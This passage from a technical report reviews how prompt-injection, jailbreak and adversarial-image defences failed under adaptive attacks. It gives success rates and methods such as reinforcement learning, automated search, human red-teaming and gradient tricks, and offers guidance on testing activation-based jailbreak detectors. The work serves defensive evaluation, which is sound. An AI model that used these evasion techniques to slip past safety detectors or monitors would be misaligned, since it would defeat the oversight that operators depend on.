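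By 2020, more developers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of whose developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one needs tuning to its target. When a developer reports that a defence survived an adaptive attack, the strength of that evidence therefore depends on how much effort went into the attack.

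### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the same approach to language models, attacking twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to divert the model from the user's task.

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The options were gradient descent, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which one language model keeps revising its attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attackers' access ranged from full knowledge of the model to seeing only its output. Against detectors, the search also received the detector's verdict and confidence score. They did not limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether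 a defence could be broken at all.

The table shows how seven of the defences performed on the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars. It compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with the adaptive search, which could make up to 800 queries per scenario. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility |
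|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Two prompting defences are Spotlighting, which marks out the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues summarise their results as a rise in attack success rate from as low as 1% for fixed attacks to above 95% for adaptive ones. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, where fixed attacks succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini, the fixed attack succeeded almost as often with Spotlighting as without it. The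 "above 95%" does not hold for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting seems to have given some protection.

The results for GPT-5 Mini also show that a fixed attack can reveal little about a model's vulnerability. The fixed attack never succeeded on this model, with or without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios when there was no defence.

Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors, though they classify text instead of reading the protected model's activations. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but Gemini completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard left utility almost unchanged but stopped very few attacks.

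The other five defences did no better:

- MetaSecAlign's developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo. The adaptive search reached 96%.
- RPO adds an optimised text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases and gradient descent in 96%.
- Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time.
- StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Reinforcement learning again succeeded every time.
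- Data Sentinel is a detector whose developers reported almost no missed attacks, including some adaptive ones. The attackers evaded it every time and had the model do their own task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

The MELON defence compares the model's normal run with a second run that uses a hidden prompt. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about this mechanism and in 95% when it had a full description. Keeping the mechanism secret therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

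Human participants did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The humans had an advantage as a group because hundreds of people made separate attempts, while the search ran once.

These success rates count a scenario as a success for the attacker if any attempt works, so the rate per attempt can be far lower. In the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, compared with 0.4% when MELON was used. Participants still broke MELON, but they needed many more attempts.

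### Web agents and visual prompt injection

A web agent is a model that carries out tasks in a browser by looking at the page, clicking and typing. In a visual prompt injection, part of the page's visible content misleads the agent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) re-evaluates defences against these injections. It is the closest of these studies to this report's subject, because the agents use a vision-language model and several of the defences inspect screenshots.

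Zhang and colleagues tested computer-use agents, which receive only a screenshot, and browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's elements. Both used Qwen3-VL-8B. They tested each defence three times on each of 180 mock web pages. The attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to its weights or gradients, and could test at most ten versions of a page. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's final action, such as requesting a file, before the defence intervened.

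| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed page | Browser-use agent, adapted page | Computer-use agent, fixed page | Computer-use agent, adapted page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not tested | 92.0% | Not tested |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
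| Embedding-I | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |

Most of the defences failed even against the fixed pages, which, averaged over all the defences, succeeded about 81% of the time on browser-use agents and 78% on computer-use agents. Adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent.

Embedding-I raised no alarm on any fixed attack page, so adapting the pages could not have improved evasion. The adapted pages still succeeded about five or six percentage points more often than the fixed ones, presumably because they were better at misleading the agent. Increases of that size for other defences are therefore weak evidence of evasion.

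The 65-point increase for SnapGuard on browser-use agents is too large for this explanation to account for. SnapGuard checks screenshots for signs of injection, and nearly all its alarms came from a measure of image complexity. Uniform borders on the fixed pages triggered this measure. The attack success rate was therefore low at first because of an incidental feature of the test pages, much like the black borders in the digit images.

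WARD's results depended more on the kind of attack than on whether the attacker adapted. On an older benchmark whose pop-ups openly state the malicious instruction, WARD reduced successful attacks to zero. It made almost no difference to the number of successful attacks when the pop-ups looked like ordinary notices and the harmful destination was not visible on screen.

### Do most defences fall within a year?

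People who follow this field sometimes say that most defences are broken within a year. The table shows the time between publication and re-evaluation for the defences above. Where the evaluators cite a conference paper, we use the conference date.

| Defence | Published | Re-evaluated | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors of adversarial images | Year to May 2017 | May 2017 | 12 or fewer |
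| Seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018 | For the 2018 conference | February 2018 | 12 or fewer |
| Thirteen defences against adversarial examples | 2018 to 2020 | February 2020 | Up to 25 |
| StruQ | February 2024 | October 2025 | 20 |
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | October 2025 | 19 |
| Protect AI | 2024 | October 2025 | 10 to 21 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 |
| RPO | November 2024 | October 2025 | 11 |
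| Circuit Breakers | December 2024 | October 2025 | 10 |
| PromptGuard, Data Sentinel | May 2025 | October 2025 | 5 |
| MetaSecAlign, PIGuard, MELON | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 |
| Model Armor | 2025 | October 2025 | 9 or fewer |
| In-Context Defense | March 2025 | November 2026 | 20 |
| Pop-ups prompt | July 2025 | November 2026 | 16 |
| WASP prompt | December 2025 | November 2026 | 11 |
| SnapGuard, VPI-Bench prompt | April 2026 | November 2026 | 7 |
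| WARD | May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 |
| DeAction | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 |
| Embedding-I, Embedding-T, LLaVA prompt | 2026 | November 2026 | 10 or fewer |

Of the 52 defences, 34 failed a re-evaluation within 12 months and four failed one later. The dates for the other 14 are too vague to tell. The claim therefore holds for this group even if all 14 took more than a year. Many papers circulate as drafts before the conference, so some intervals would be longer if counted from the draft, but at least eight of the 34 would have to exceed 12 months to eliminate the majority.

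These intervals are weak evidence of how long a defence can survive, though. Carlini and Wagner examined only detectors from the preceding year, so they could not have found a longer interval. Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve of their targets in a single project, whether those were three months old or twenty. The intervals mostly reflect when a capable group tested the defence. The evidence better supports the claim that most defences fail their first serious adaptive test.

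### Defences missing from the count

That statement covers only defences that evaluators chose to test, and they chose in different ways. Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors in the first seven papers on detection, which left little room for picking easy targets, and all ten failed. Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from one conference's accepted papers, and seven failed. With only nine cases, that result is compatible with a true failure rate from about 40% to 97%. The thirteen defences from 2020 should have been harder to break than average, since their developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

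Nasr and colleagues left out three defences, CaMeL, Tool Filter and IPIGuard, because the attack was certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. With these defences, the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so an injected instruction cannot change the plan. They note that such defences suit a limited set of tasks and reduce utility. Still, if all three had been included and had held, 12 of 15 defences would have failed instead of 12 of 12.

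Evaluators can also unintentionally weaken a defence. Zhang and colleagues replaced DeAction's guard model with Qwen3-VL-8B and did not tune any defence to their pages. DeAction might have done better in its original form.

Published results are also biased towards successful attacks. A successful attack shows that a defence can be broken, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker was not good enough, so researchers have less reason to write it up. Independent researchers have probably never tested most published defences against adaptive attacks, and nobody knows how many would fail.

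The best-known defence to have lasted is adversarial training, one of the two ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues did not break. The developer generates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. On a standard set of small photographs, the best such classifier in 2021 was right about 79% of the time when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 out of 255, and about 59% when the limit was 10. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the method's drawbacks: it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against kinds of change that were absent from training.

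Randomised smoothing has also withstood adaptive attacks. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and a proof guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the result. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, an attacker can typically exceed that size without a person noticing the change, and the method needs a lot of computation.

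A defence can also appear to work because it was tested only against a fixed attack. Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD on their own attack pages, and the attack success rate fell from about 90% to zero. The retrained detector also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups on browser-use agents and 38.9% on computer-use agents, compared with 1.1% before. They do not report adapting the attack again after retraining, so the zero, too, was measured against a fixed attack.

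### Does a jailbreak have to leave a trace?

Activation-based detectors might seem harder to evade than the defences above, because a model can only give a harmful answer if its activations represent the harmful request in some way. An attacker who removed every sign of the request from the activations would also stop the model from giving the answer.

The traces that Liang and colleagues found with LoD fit this argument. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, offer a mathematical version for vision-language models. Suppose that the attacker wants a particular harmful response *X* out of *N* possible ones and encodes it in a text *Y*₁ and an image *Y*₂. From Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, they derive a lower limit on the probability *P*ₑ that the model gives some other response:

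*P*ₑ ≥ (*H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*₁, *Y*₂) − 1) / log₂ *N*

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the response, and *I* is the information that the text and image carry about it. If there are *N* = 1,024 equally likely responses, *H*(*X*) and log₂ *N* are both 10. An input that carries 4 bits about the intended response must fail at least (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 50% of the time. With 9 bits or more, this lower bound is zero.

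The inequality supports the idea that a jailbreak has to convey what the attacker wants. It doesn't show that a detector can recognise the jailbreak, because a benign request also has to convey what the user wants. To connect information with detection, Kao and colleagues use the entropy gap, the difference in the randomness of pixel values between two parts of an image. They claim that an attacker who minimises this gap, and a similar gap in the text, also minimises the information in the input. This is doubtful, because an image with the same sentence printed in both halves has no entropy gap, yet a model can still read the sentence.

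Kao and colleagues acknowledge that many techniques could bypass their detector, which they designed mainly for two known attacks and tested on images without ordinary noise. They also built an attack that balances success against stealth, which suggests they think attackers can avoid leaving obvious traces.

The main reply to the trace argument is that the observed traces come from attacks that nobody optimised to hide them. Liang and colleagues describe the attacks in their tests as "primarily optimized for cheating the LVLMs at the output layer". Such attacks are not designed to change the intermediate layers in any particular way, so any traces they leave there are by-products. Carlini and Wagner found the same with adversarial images, whose supposedly intrinsic properties disappeared once attackers tried to avoid them.

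The argument also doesn't establish that a detector will catch the request. Even if the activations must contain the request in some form, a detector computes only one score from them, and that score needs to be high for every input that leads to a harmful answer, including inputs unlike any the developer has seen. The general evidence on detectors that read activations is discouraging. A study of language-model monitors found that attackers could often reduce recall from 100% to 0% while 90% of jailbreaks still worked.

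A weaker version of the trace argument survives, in which hiding the traces makes an attack harder. The density detector for digits nearly doubled the distortion an attack needed, and MELON reduced the success rate per attempt. How much harder a given detector makes an attack has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the argument. The audit of published claims about vision-language detectors covers the measurements available for them.

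### Detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for image classifiers, detecting adversarial examples is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it seems. Detection is appealing partly because it seems easier than making a model robust, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the right answer.

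The theorem concerns a classifier that may also reject an input. Such a system is robust around an image *x* at distance *ε* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every altered image within *ε* of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn this system into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance *ε*/2. Given a possibly altered image *x̂*, the new classifier works as follows:

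1. Run the original system on *x̂*. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search all images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose the attacker has moved *x* by at most *ε*/2 to produce *x̂*. The search in step 2 will succeed, because *x* itself lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the system accepts it. The search may find another image *x*′ first, but *x*′ is within *ε*/2 of *x̂*, which is within *ε*/2 of *x*, so *x*′ is within *ε* of *x*. The original system correctly labels every image it accepts in that range, so the new classifier returns the right label.

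Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. He also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at *ε*/2 can be turned into a detector robust at *ε*. A detector can therefore tolerate changes about twice as large as a classifier can, but no larger.

The construction is far too slow to use, since step 2 means searching an enormous space of images, but it can help check published claims. Anyone who claims 90% robustness with detection at a distance of 8/255 is implicitly claiming that a slow classifier could reach 90% at 4/255. The best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr doubts that extra computation alone could close this gap, because a shortage of data, not of computation, seems to limit robust classifiers, and his construction needs no extra data.

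He applied the check to 14 published detectors. Where the developers gave only error rates, he estimated robustness by subtracting the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier far better than any known one. One detector's claimed robustness was at least 75% at a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. Another detector, from Lee and colleagues in 2018, scored a classifier's hidden features by Mahalanobis distance. Its claimed robustness was at least 81%, compared with 59% for the best classifier.

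One of the 12 detectors had been tested against an adaptive attack. Its developers reported a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 19%, and the classifier's own error rate was 5%. Subtracting all three from 100% leaves an accuracy of 56%, while the best classifier at half the distance reached 10%. Tramèr concludes that the adaptive attack was probably too weak. Most of the other developers had tested only against fixed attacks.

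Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier was provably correct on 39% of images at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

Jailbreaks only partly meet the theorem's assumptions. The attacker must stay within a fixed distance of an original image, and the distance must obey the triangle inequality, which the last step of the proof uses. An optimised perturbation with a limit on each pixel satisfies both conditions. A picture of a written request does not start from an original image, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also counts rejecting an unaltered image as an error, whereas a jailbreak detector may rightly flag an unaltered harmful request.

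For jailbreaks, the link to classification is more direct than in Tramèr's setting. A model with a detector either answers a request or blocks it, by refusing or flagging it. To resist every perturbation up to some size, the combined system must block a harmful request however the attacker changes the image within that limit, and still answer benign requests. This makes it a robust classifier with two classes. Such a system may still be possible, and two classes may be easier than many, but adding a detector does not replace robust classification with an easier problem.

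## Designing and running an adaptive evaluation

In an adaptive evaluation, people who know how a detector works try to evade it. Their failure to do so is evidence that the detector is robust, but weaker evidence than a mathematical proof. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* finds no defence that combines provable guarantees, scalability and practical robustness against the attacks that deployed multimodal systems face. Testers therefore have to attack the detector and judge how strongly any failed attacks support its robustness.

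*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed guidance. Its advice is for image classifiers, but most of it also applies to jailbreak detectors. The paper explains that random testing is not enough because it can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it much sooner.

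### Stating the threat model

A claim that a detector is "robust to jailbreaks" is too vague to test. A critic could refute it by altering the model's weights, and the developer could dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in advance. For a vision-language model with a detector, the statement should answer these questions:

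- Which requests does the attacker want answered, and what counts as an answer?
- What does the attacker know about the model and the detector, including the layers it reads, its training data and its threshold?
- What does the attacker see after each attempt?
- Can the attacker change the image, the text or both, and by how much?
- How many attempts does the attacker get, and what happens after an alarm?

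Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers with full access to the system, those who see its output scores, and those who see only its final output. Evaluating activation-based detectors requires a fourth category of attacker, because the model's weights may be public while the detector is private.

| Access | What the attacker can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and detector | Gradients of the answer and of the detector's score | An open model with a published detector |
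| Model only | Gradients of the answer, and a home-made copy of the detector | An open model with a private detector |
| Scores | The detector's score after each attempt | A moderation service that returns a confidence value |
| Answers | Only the answer or a notice that the system blocked the request | A public chat service |

The first case matters most. A detector that resists attackers with full access should also resist those with less, but the reverse doesn't follow.

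An evaluation that limits how much an attacker can change the image needs to justify the limit. Researchers often allow each colour value to change by no more than a fixed amount, such as 8 out of 255. This makes results comparable, but someone using a public chat service can upload any picture. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because a system that fails within the limits will almost certainly fail without them. Passing within the limits is much weaker evidence of how the system will perform without them, so a detector meant for public use also needs a test with unrestricted images. Similarly, a test that changes only the image doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who also rewords the request.

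An evaluation should treat limits on queries and computing power separately. A query limit can be realistic because an operator can count queries and block a user who makes too many, but no operator can limit what attackers compute on their own hardware. Carlini and colleagues point out that almost any realistic attacker who could run 100 steps of gradient descent could also run 1,000. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence has no real computational security if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in 24 hours.

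The web-agent study by Zhang and colleagues has an unusually clear threat model. The attacker could change a pop-up and the page behind it, but not the user's task, the agent or the defence, and pixel perturbations were out of scope. The attacker also could not reuse anything learned on one page when attacking another. A real attacker would have no reason to follow that last restriction, so the measured success rates may understate the risk.

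Testers should claim to have broken a detector only if their attack stays within the developer's stated threat model. Suppose a developer claims robustness only to pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255, and a tester evades the detector with a picture of written text. The result matters to anyone thinking of using the detector, but it doesn't refute the developer's claim.

### Why secrecy is a separate case

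Security researchers assume that attackers know about the detector. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about its design is public. Attackers can learn about the design from former employees, published papers, and the system's responses.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to depend on a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but most parts of an activation-based detector don't. An operator can change a threshold in seconds, but an attacker who sees which inputs the detector flags can estimate it. Replacing a learned projection or classifier requires new training and a new threshold, and an attacker may be able to train a good enough copy. Random values drawn afresh for each input can meet both conditions, provided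 the attacker knows how the system draws them.

Secrecy may still make attacks harder, as it did modestly with MELON. A tester can measure this effect by running the evaluation with and without full knowledge, and can report the two results separately. The full-knowledge result should be the main result because it remains valid if the secret leaks.

Carlini and Wagner included an attacker unaware of the detector in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even against such an attacker. According to Carlini and colleagues, the pair now regret not making this clear and discourage others from citing the study to support that threat model.

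### Defining success

An attacker needs a harmful answer and no alarm in the same attempt, so separate rates for the two goals can't replace the joint success rate. Suppose that, in 100 attempts, 60 escape the detector, 50 draw a harmful answer and 20 do both:

| | Harmful answer | No harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes the detector | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Flagged | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

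The joint success rate is 20%. The detector flags 40% of all attempts but 60% of the successful jailbreaks (30 of 50).

The totals alone would not determine the joint rate. With 60 escapes and 50 harmful answers in 100 attempts, the overlap could be from 10 to 50 attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives 60% × 50% = 30%, which is correct only if escaping the detector and getting a harmful answer are independent. They rarely are, because changes that hide a request from the detector may also stop the model from understanding it.

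To fill in the table, the tester must let the model answer even when the detector flags the input. In normal use the system would block those requests, so the tester could not see whether the attack had worked on the model.

The joint success rate also depends on the detector's threshold. A detector that flags every input reduces the rate to zero but is useless. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) therefore reports the success rate at a fixed false positive rate. "SR@5" is the share of attacks that achieve both goals when the detector flags 5% of benign inputs. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught 6%, or that 94% fooled the classifier and the detector caught none of those. The developer should set the threshold on separate benign data before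 the attack begins.

One detector that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked shows how far this measure can differ from a static result. The detector compared a classifier's activations with stored signatures, and it had an AUROC of 0.994 against a simple one-step attack. Its developers had reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time. With the same limit on changes to the image, Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time at a 5% false positive rate.

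### Attempts, requests and alarms

In the example, the 100 attempts could be ten attempts at each of ten harmful requests. If the 20 successes are spread evenly, the attacker gets an answer to all ten requests. If they are concentrated on two requests, the attacker fails on the other eight. The success rate per attempt is 20% in both cases, but the success rate per request is 100% in the first case and 20% in the second. The rate per request shows what a persistent attacker can obtain, and the rate per attempt shows how much work it takes.

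Alarms matter too if the operator acts on them. Zhang and colleagues ended a run at the first alarm. Suppose a service likewise bans a user at the first alarm, and each attempt has the probabilities in the table: a 20% chance of joint success, a 40% chance of an alarm and a 40% chance of neither. An attacker who keeps trying until they achieve joint success or are banned succeeds with probability 20 / (20 + 40), or one in three. This calculation assumes that the attacker can't practise elsewhere. Someone with a copy of the model and detector could find a working input offline and submit it only once.

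### Deciding what counts as a harmful answer

An attack that avoids an immediate refusal may still fail, because the model may give vague or wrong information, or begin agreeably and then refuse. The tester should write down the criteria for a harmful answer before running the attack, since it is tempting to loosen or tighten them after seeing the results.

Most evaluations use a language model as the judge because people can't read thousands of answers. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs. The risk is greater in an adaptive test than in a static one because an automated attack that keeps whatever the judge scores highly also keeps the judge's mistakes. A small error rate on ordinary answers can then become a large one among the reported successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their successful attacks by hand. If there are too many to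 check, the tester can use a second judge that had no part in the attack and have people read a random sample.

The judge must also be independent of the defence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop a model from revealing secrets in its instructions. One defence blocked any answer that contained text from those instructions, and the scoring program found no leaks in thousands of attacks. But the scoring program also relied on matching text. It counted a leak only if the answer contained the secret, the assistant's name or a long phrase from the instructions, word for word. An answer that revealed a secret in altered form could have passed both checks. The same thing could happen if a jailbreak detector and the judge both relied on refusal words.

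### Attacking the decision the detector makes

The attack should target the complete system that the operator would run, including image resizing, every layer the detector reads and the final threshold. The tester should then save each attack image as an ordinary file and run it through the system again, because rounding the pixel values can undo an attack that worked in memory. An attack that fails on the saved file shouldn't count as a success.

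An attack on a model with a detector must both make the model comply and evade the detector, and it can fail because it balances these goals badly. Attacks usually minimise a weighted sum of the model's score and the detector's score. Bryniarski and colleagues describe a common result, which they call perturbation waste. Suppose the detector flags scores above 0.5. An attack that lowers the score to 0.1 while the model still refuses has used up changes to the image that it needed to make the model comply. A different weight might have succeeded, but the best weight can change during the search. Bryniarski and colleagues avoided the problem by optimising only for a goal that the input had not yet met. This reduced the accuracy of four protected classifiers to zero, while the detectors ranked attacks no better than chance.

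The attack must also optimise for something that corresponds to real success. Tramèr and colleagues found that a defence with a separate detector for each class of image had been tested with the wrong objective. Its developers' attack tried to pass the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, but an attacker needs to pass only the one for the class that the classifier reports. Correcting the objective reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%. A jailbreak evaluation has the same problem if it rewards answers for starting agreeably, since such answers can still contain nothing harmful.

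Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack that targets the whole defence and adding to it only when it fails, because each extra component is another possible reason for failure. For example, one team of developers combined four terms in a single objective, and all four would have had to improve together.

### Neighbour searches, random steps and memory

Gradient attacks use calculations of how a small change in the input affects the detector's score. Some detectors contain steps that make this hard to calculate, and their developers may conclude that gradient attacks don't apply.

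The neighbour search in KCD, one of the two RCS detectors, leaves the score with a usable gradient most of the time. While the same stored example remains the 50th-nearest, the distance to it changes smoothly. When another example takes its place, the gradient jumps. A tester can replace this abrupt switch with a smooth approximation to guide the attack, but the final success count must come from the exact detector.

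If the attack evades the approximation but not the exact detector, the approximation may be poor. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues call this a transfer failure in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), and they also apply the term to attacks that leave the detector out of the calculation. The remedy is a closer approximation, or a search method that needs only the exact score.

Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that counted how many steps an attack algorithm needed to change an image's label. Its developers had tested it with an approximate gradient, but such approximations work only for functions that are already almost smooth. For this part of the defence, Tramèr and colleagues instead searched directly between an ordinary image and a strongly altered one, without using a gradient. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero on one dataset and below 1% on another, and the detector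 caught none of the altered images.

If a detector makes random choices, an evaluation needs to run each attack several times. If the detector flags a particular jailbreak 90% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised classifier mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could defeat it by resubmitting the same image. Carlini and colleagues suggest first fixing the random choices to a single value. If the attack still fails, randomness is not the cause, and the attack is probably faulty.

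A few detectors also change as they run. JailDAM updates its memory during use, so the tester should either restore the same memory before each attempt or let the attacker influence it, and should report which they did.

### Using several kinds of attacker

An evaluation needs several kinds of attack because each has its own weaknesses.

| Attacker | What it needs | Where it is strong | Main weakness |
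|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights of the model and detector | Pixel changes | Uninformative gradients |
| Search | A score or verdict after each attempt | Text and image layout | Many queries |
| Learned, such as a language model trained by trial and error | A score and many attempts | Text | Cost, and a tendency to exploit the judge |
| Human | Use of the system and a description of the defence | Unfamiliar ideas | Cost and uneven skill |

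Two versions of the same gradient method count as one kind of attack. The tester also shouldn't rely on an attack that the developer used to train the detector, since the detector may have learned patterns specific to that attack.

For vision-language models, the best attack depends on which input the attacker can change. Gradients are effective on pixels but unreliable on text. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a standard gradient-guided attack on text, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 tokens. They generally recommend methods that work directly with text, and their human participants did better than the automated search. Human testers should receive a full description of the detector.

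Tests of image attacks should not rely entirely on transfer attacks, in which the tester finds an input that works on a substitute model and then tries it on the target model. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so their failure doesn't show that a defence is strong.

Each attack also needs tuning to the particular defence. Developers often reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence and call the test adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They also compared their own attacks with AutoAttack, an automated set of strong attacks, on the four defences tested with both. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that their attacks broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many detectors.

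The tester should combine the results request by request. Suppose the gradient attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests and the search succeeds on 25, with ten in common. An attacker who can use both succeeds on 45. In general, the combined rate over *n* requests is

(1/*n*) ∑ᵢ maxₐ *w*(*i*, *a*),

where *w*(*i*, *a*) is 1 if attack *a* achieves joint success on request *i* and 0 otherwise. Reporting only the best single attack would give 30% in this example.

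### Gradient masking

An attack fails either because no successful input exists within the threat model or because the attack didn't find one. Attacks commonly miss successful inputs because of gradient masking, where the gradients carry too little information to guide the search. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) points out that developers can cause gradient masking unintentionally.

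LoD's design shows how this could happen in an activation-based detector. Each layer's classifier ends in a sigmoid, whose slope is *p*(1 − *p*) when its output is *p*. The slope is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at *p* = 0.9999. When the classifier scores an input as almost certainly unsafe, the gradient through the sigmoid almost vanishes, and a basic gradient attack may make no progress. The small gradient doesn't make the detector harder to evade, though. The tester can detect the problem by examining the number that enters the sigmoid, which still changes when *p* barely does.

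A defence for image classifiers shows how misleading the result can be. It kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image made the classifier's output jump. Combined with adversarial training, its claimed accuracy on attacked images was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 slightly different versions of each image to find the overall direction that improved the attack.

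Gradients can be partly informative, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time may therefore still miss many inputs that would work.

### Checking whether a failed attack means anything

Several simple comparisons can expose a weak attack:

| Comparison | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
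| Remove the detector | The attack often draws harmful answers | It cannot jailbreak the model |
| Allow larger changes to the input | Success stays the same or rises | The search gets stuck or discards successes |
| Double the number of steps | Success hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Compare full access with scores or answers only | Full access does at least as well | Gradient masking |
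| Compare with random changes | The optimised attack does better | The optimisation isn't working |

The first comparison is essential for jailbreaks because the joint success rate will be low even with a poor detector if the model would have refused nearly every attempt anyway.

A larger budget allows everything a smaller one does, so attack success should never fall as the budget grows, but software errors can make it fall in practice. Pintor and colleagues found that attack programs in the four most widely used libraries returned the last image they had tried, even if an earlier one had succeeded. They also cite two evaluations that stopped after only seven and ten steps.

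Doubling the number of steps is a good check for gradient attacks on images but a weaker one for searches over text. Deep and colleagues found that no defence broke completely in 25 rounds of ten attacks each. When they continued for up to 500 rounds, five defences broke completely, between rounds 39 and 277. Success came suddenly after a long period with almost none. One defence lasted until round 277, so a tester who compared 100 rounds with 200 would have seen no complete break at either point and might have concluded that more rounds would not help.

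Comparing attacks with different levels of access helps detect gradient masking, because an attacker with full access can do everything that one with less access can. If a search using only scores succeeds where the gradient attack fails, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing results on individual inputs as well as averages, because two attacks can have the same average success rate but succeed on different inputs. Comparing access levels is less useful for text, where gradient attacks often do badly even without masking.

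Another standard check removes the limit on how much the attack can change the image. An attack on an image classifier must then succeed, since it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If the attack still fails, it is faulty.

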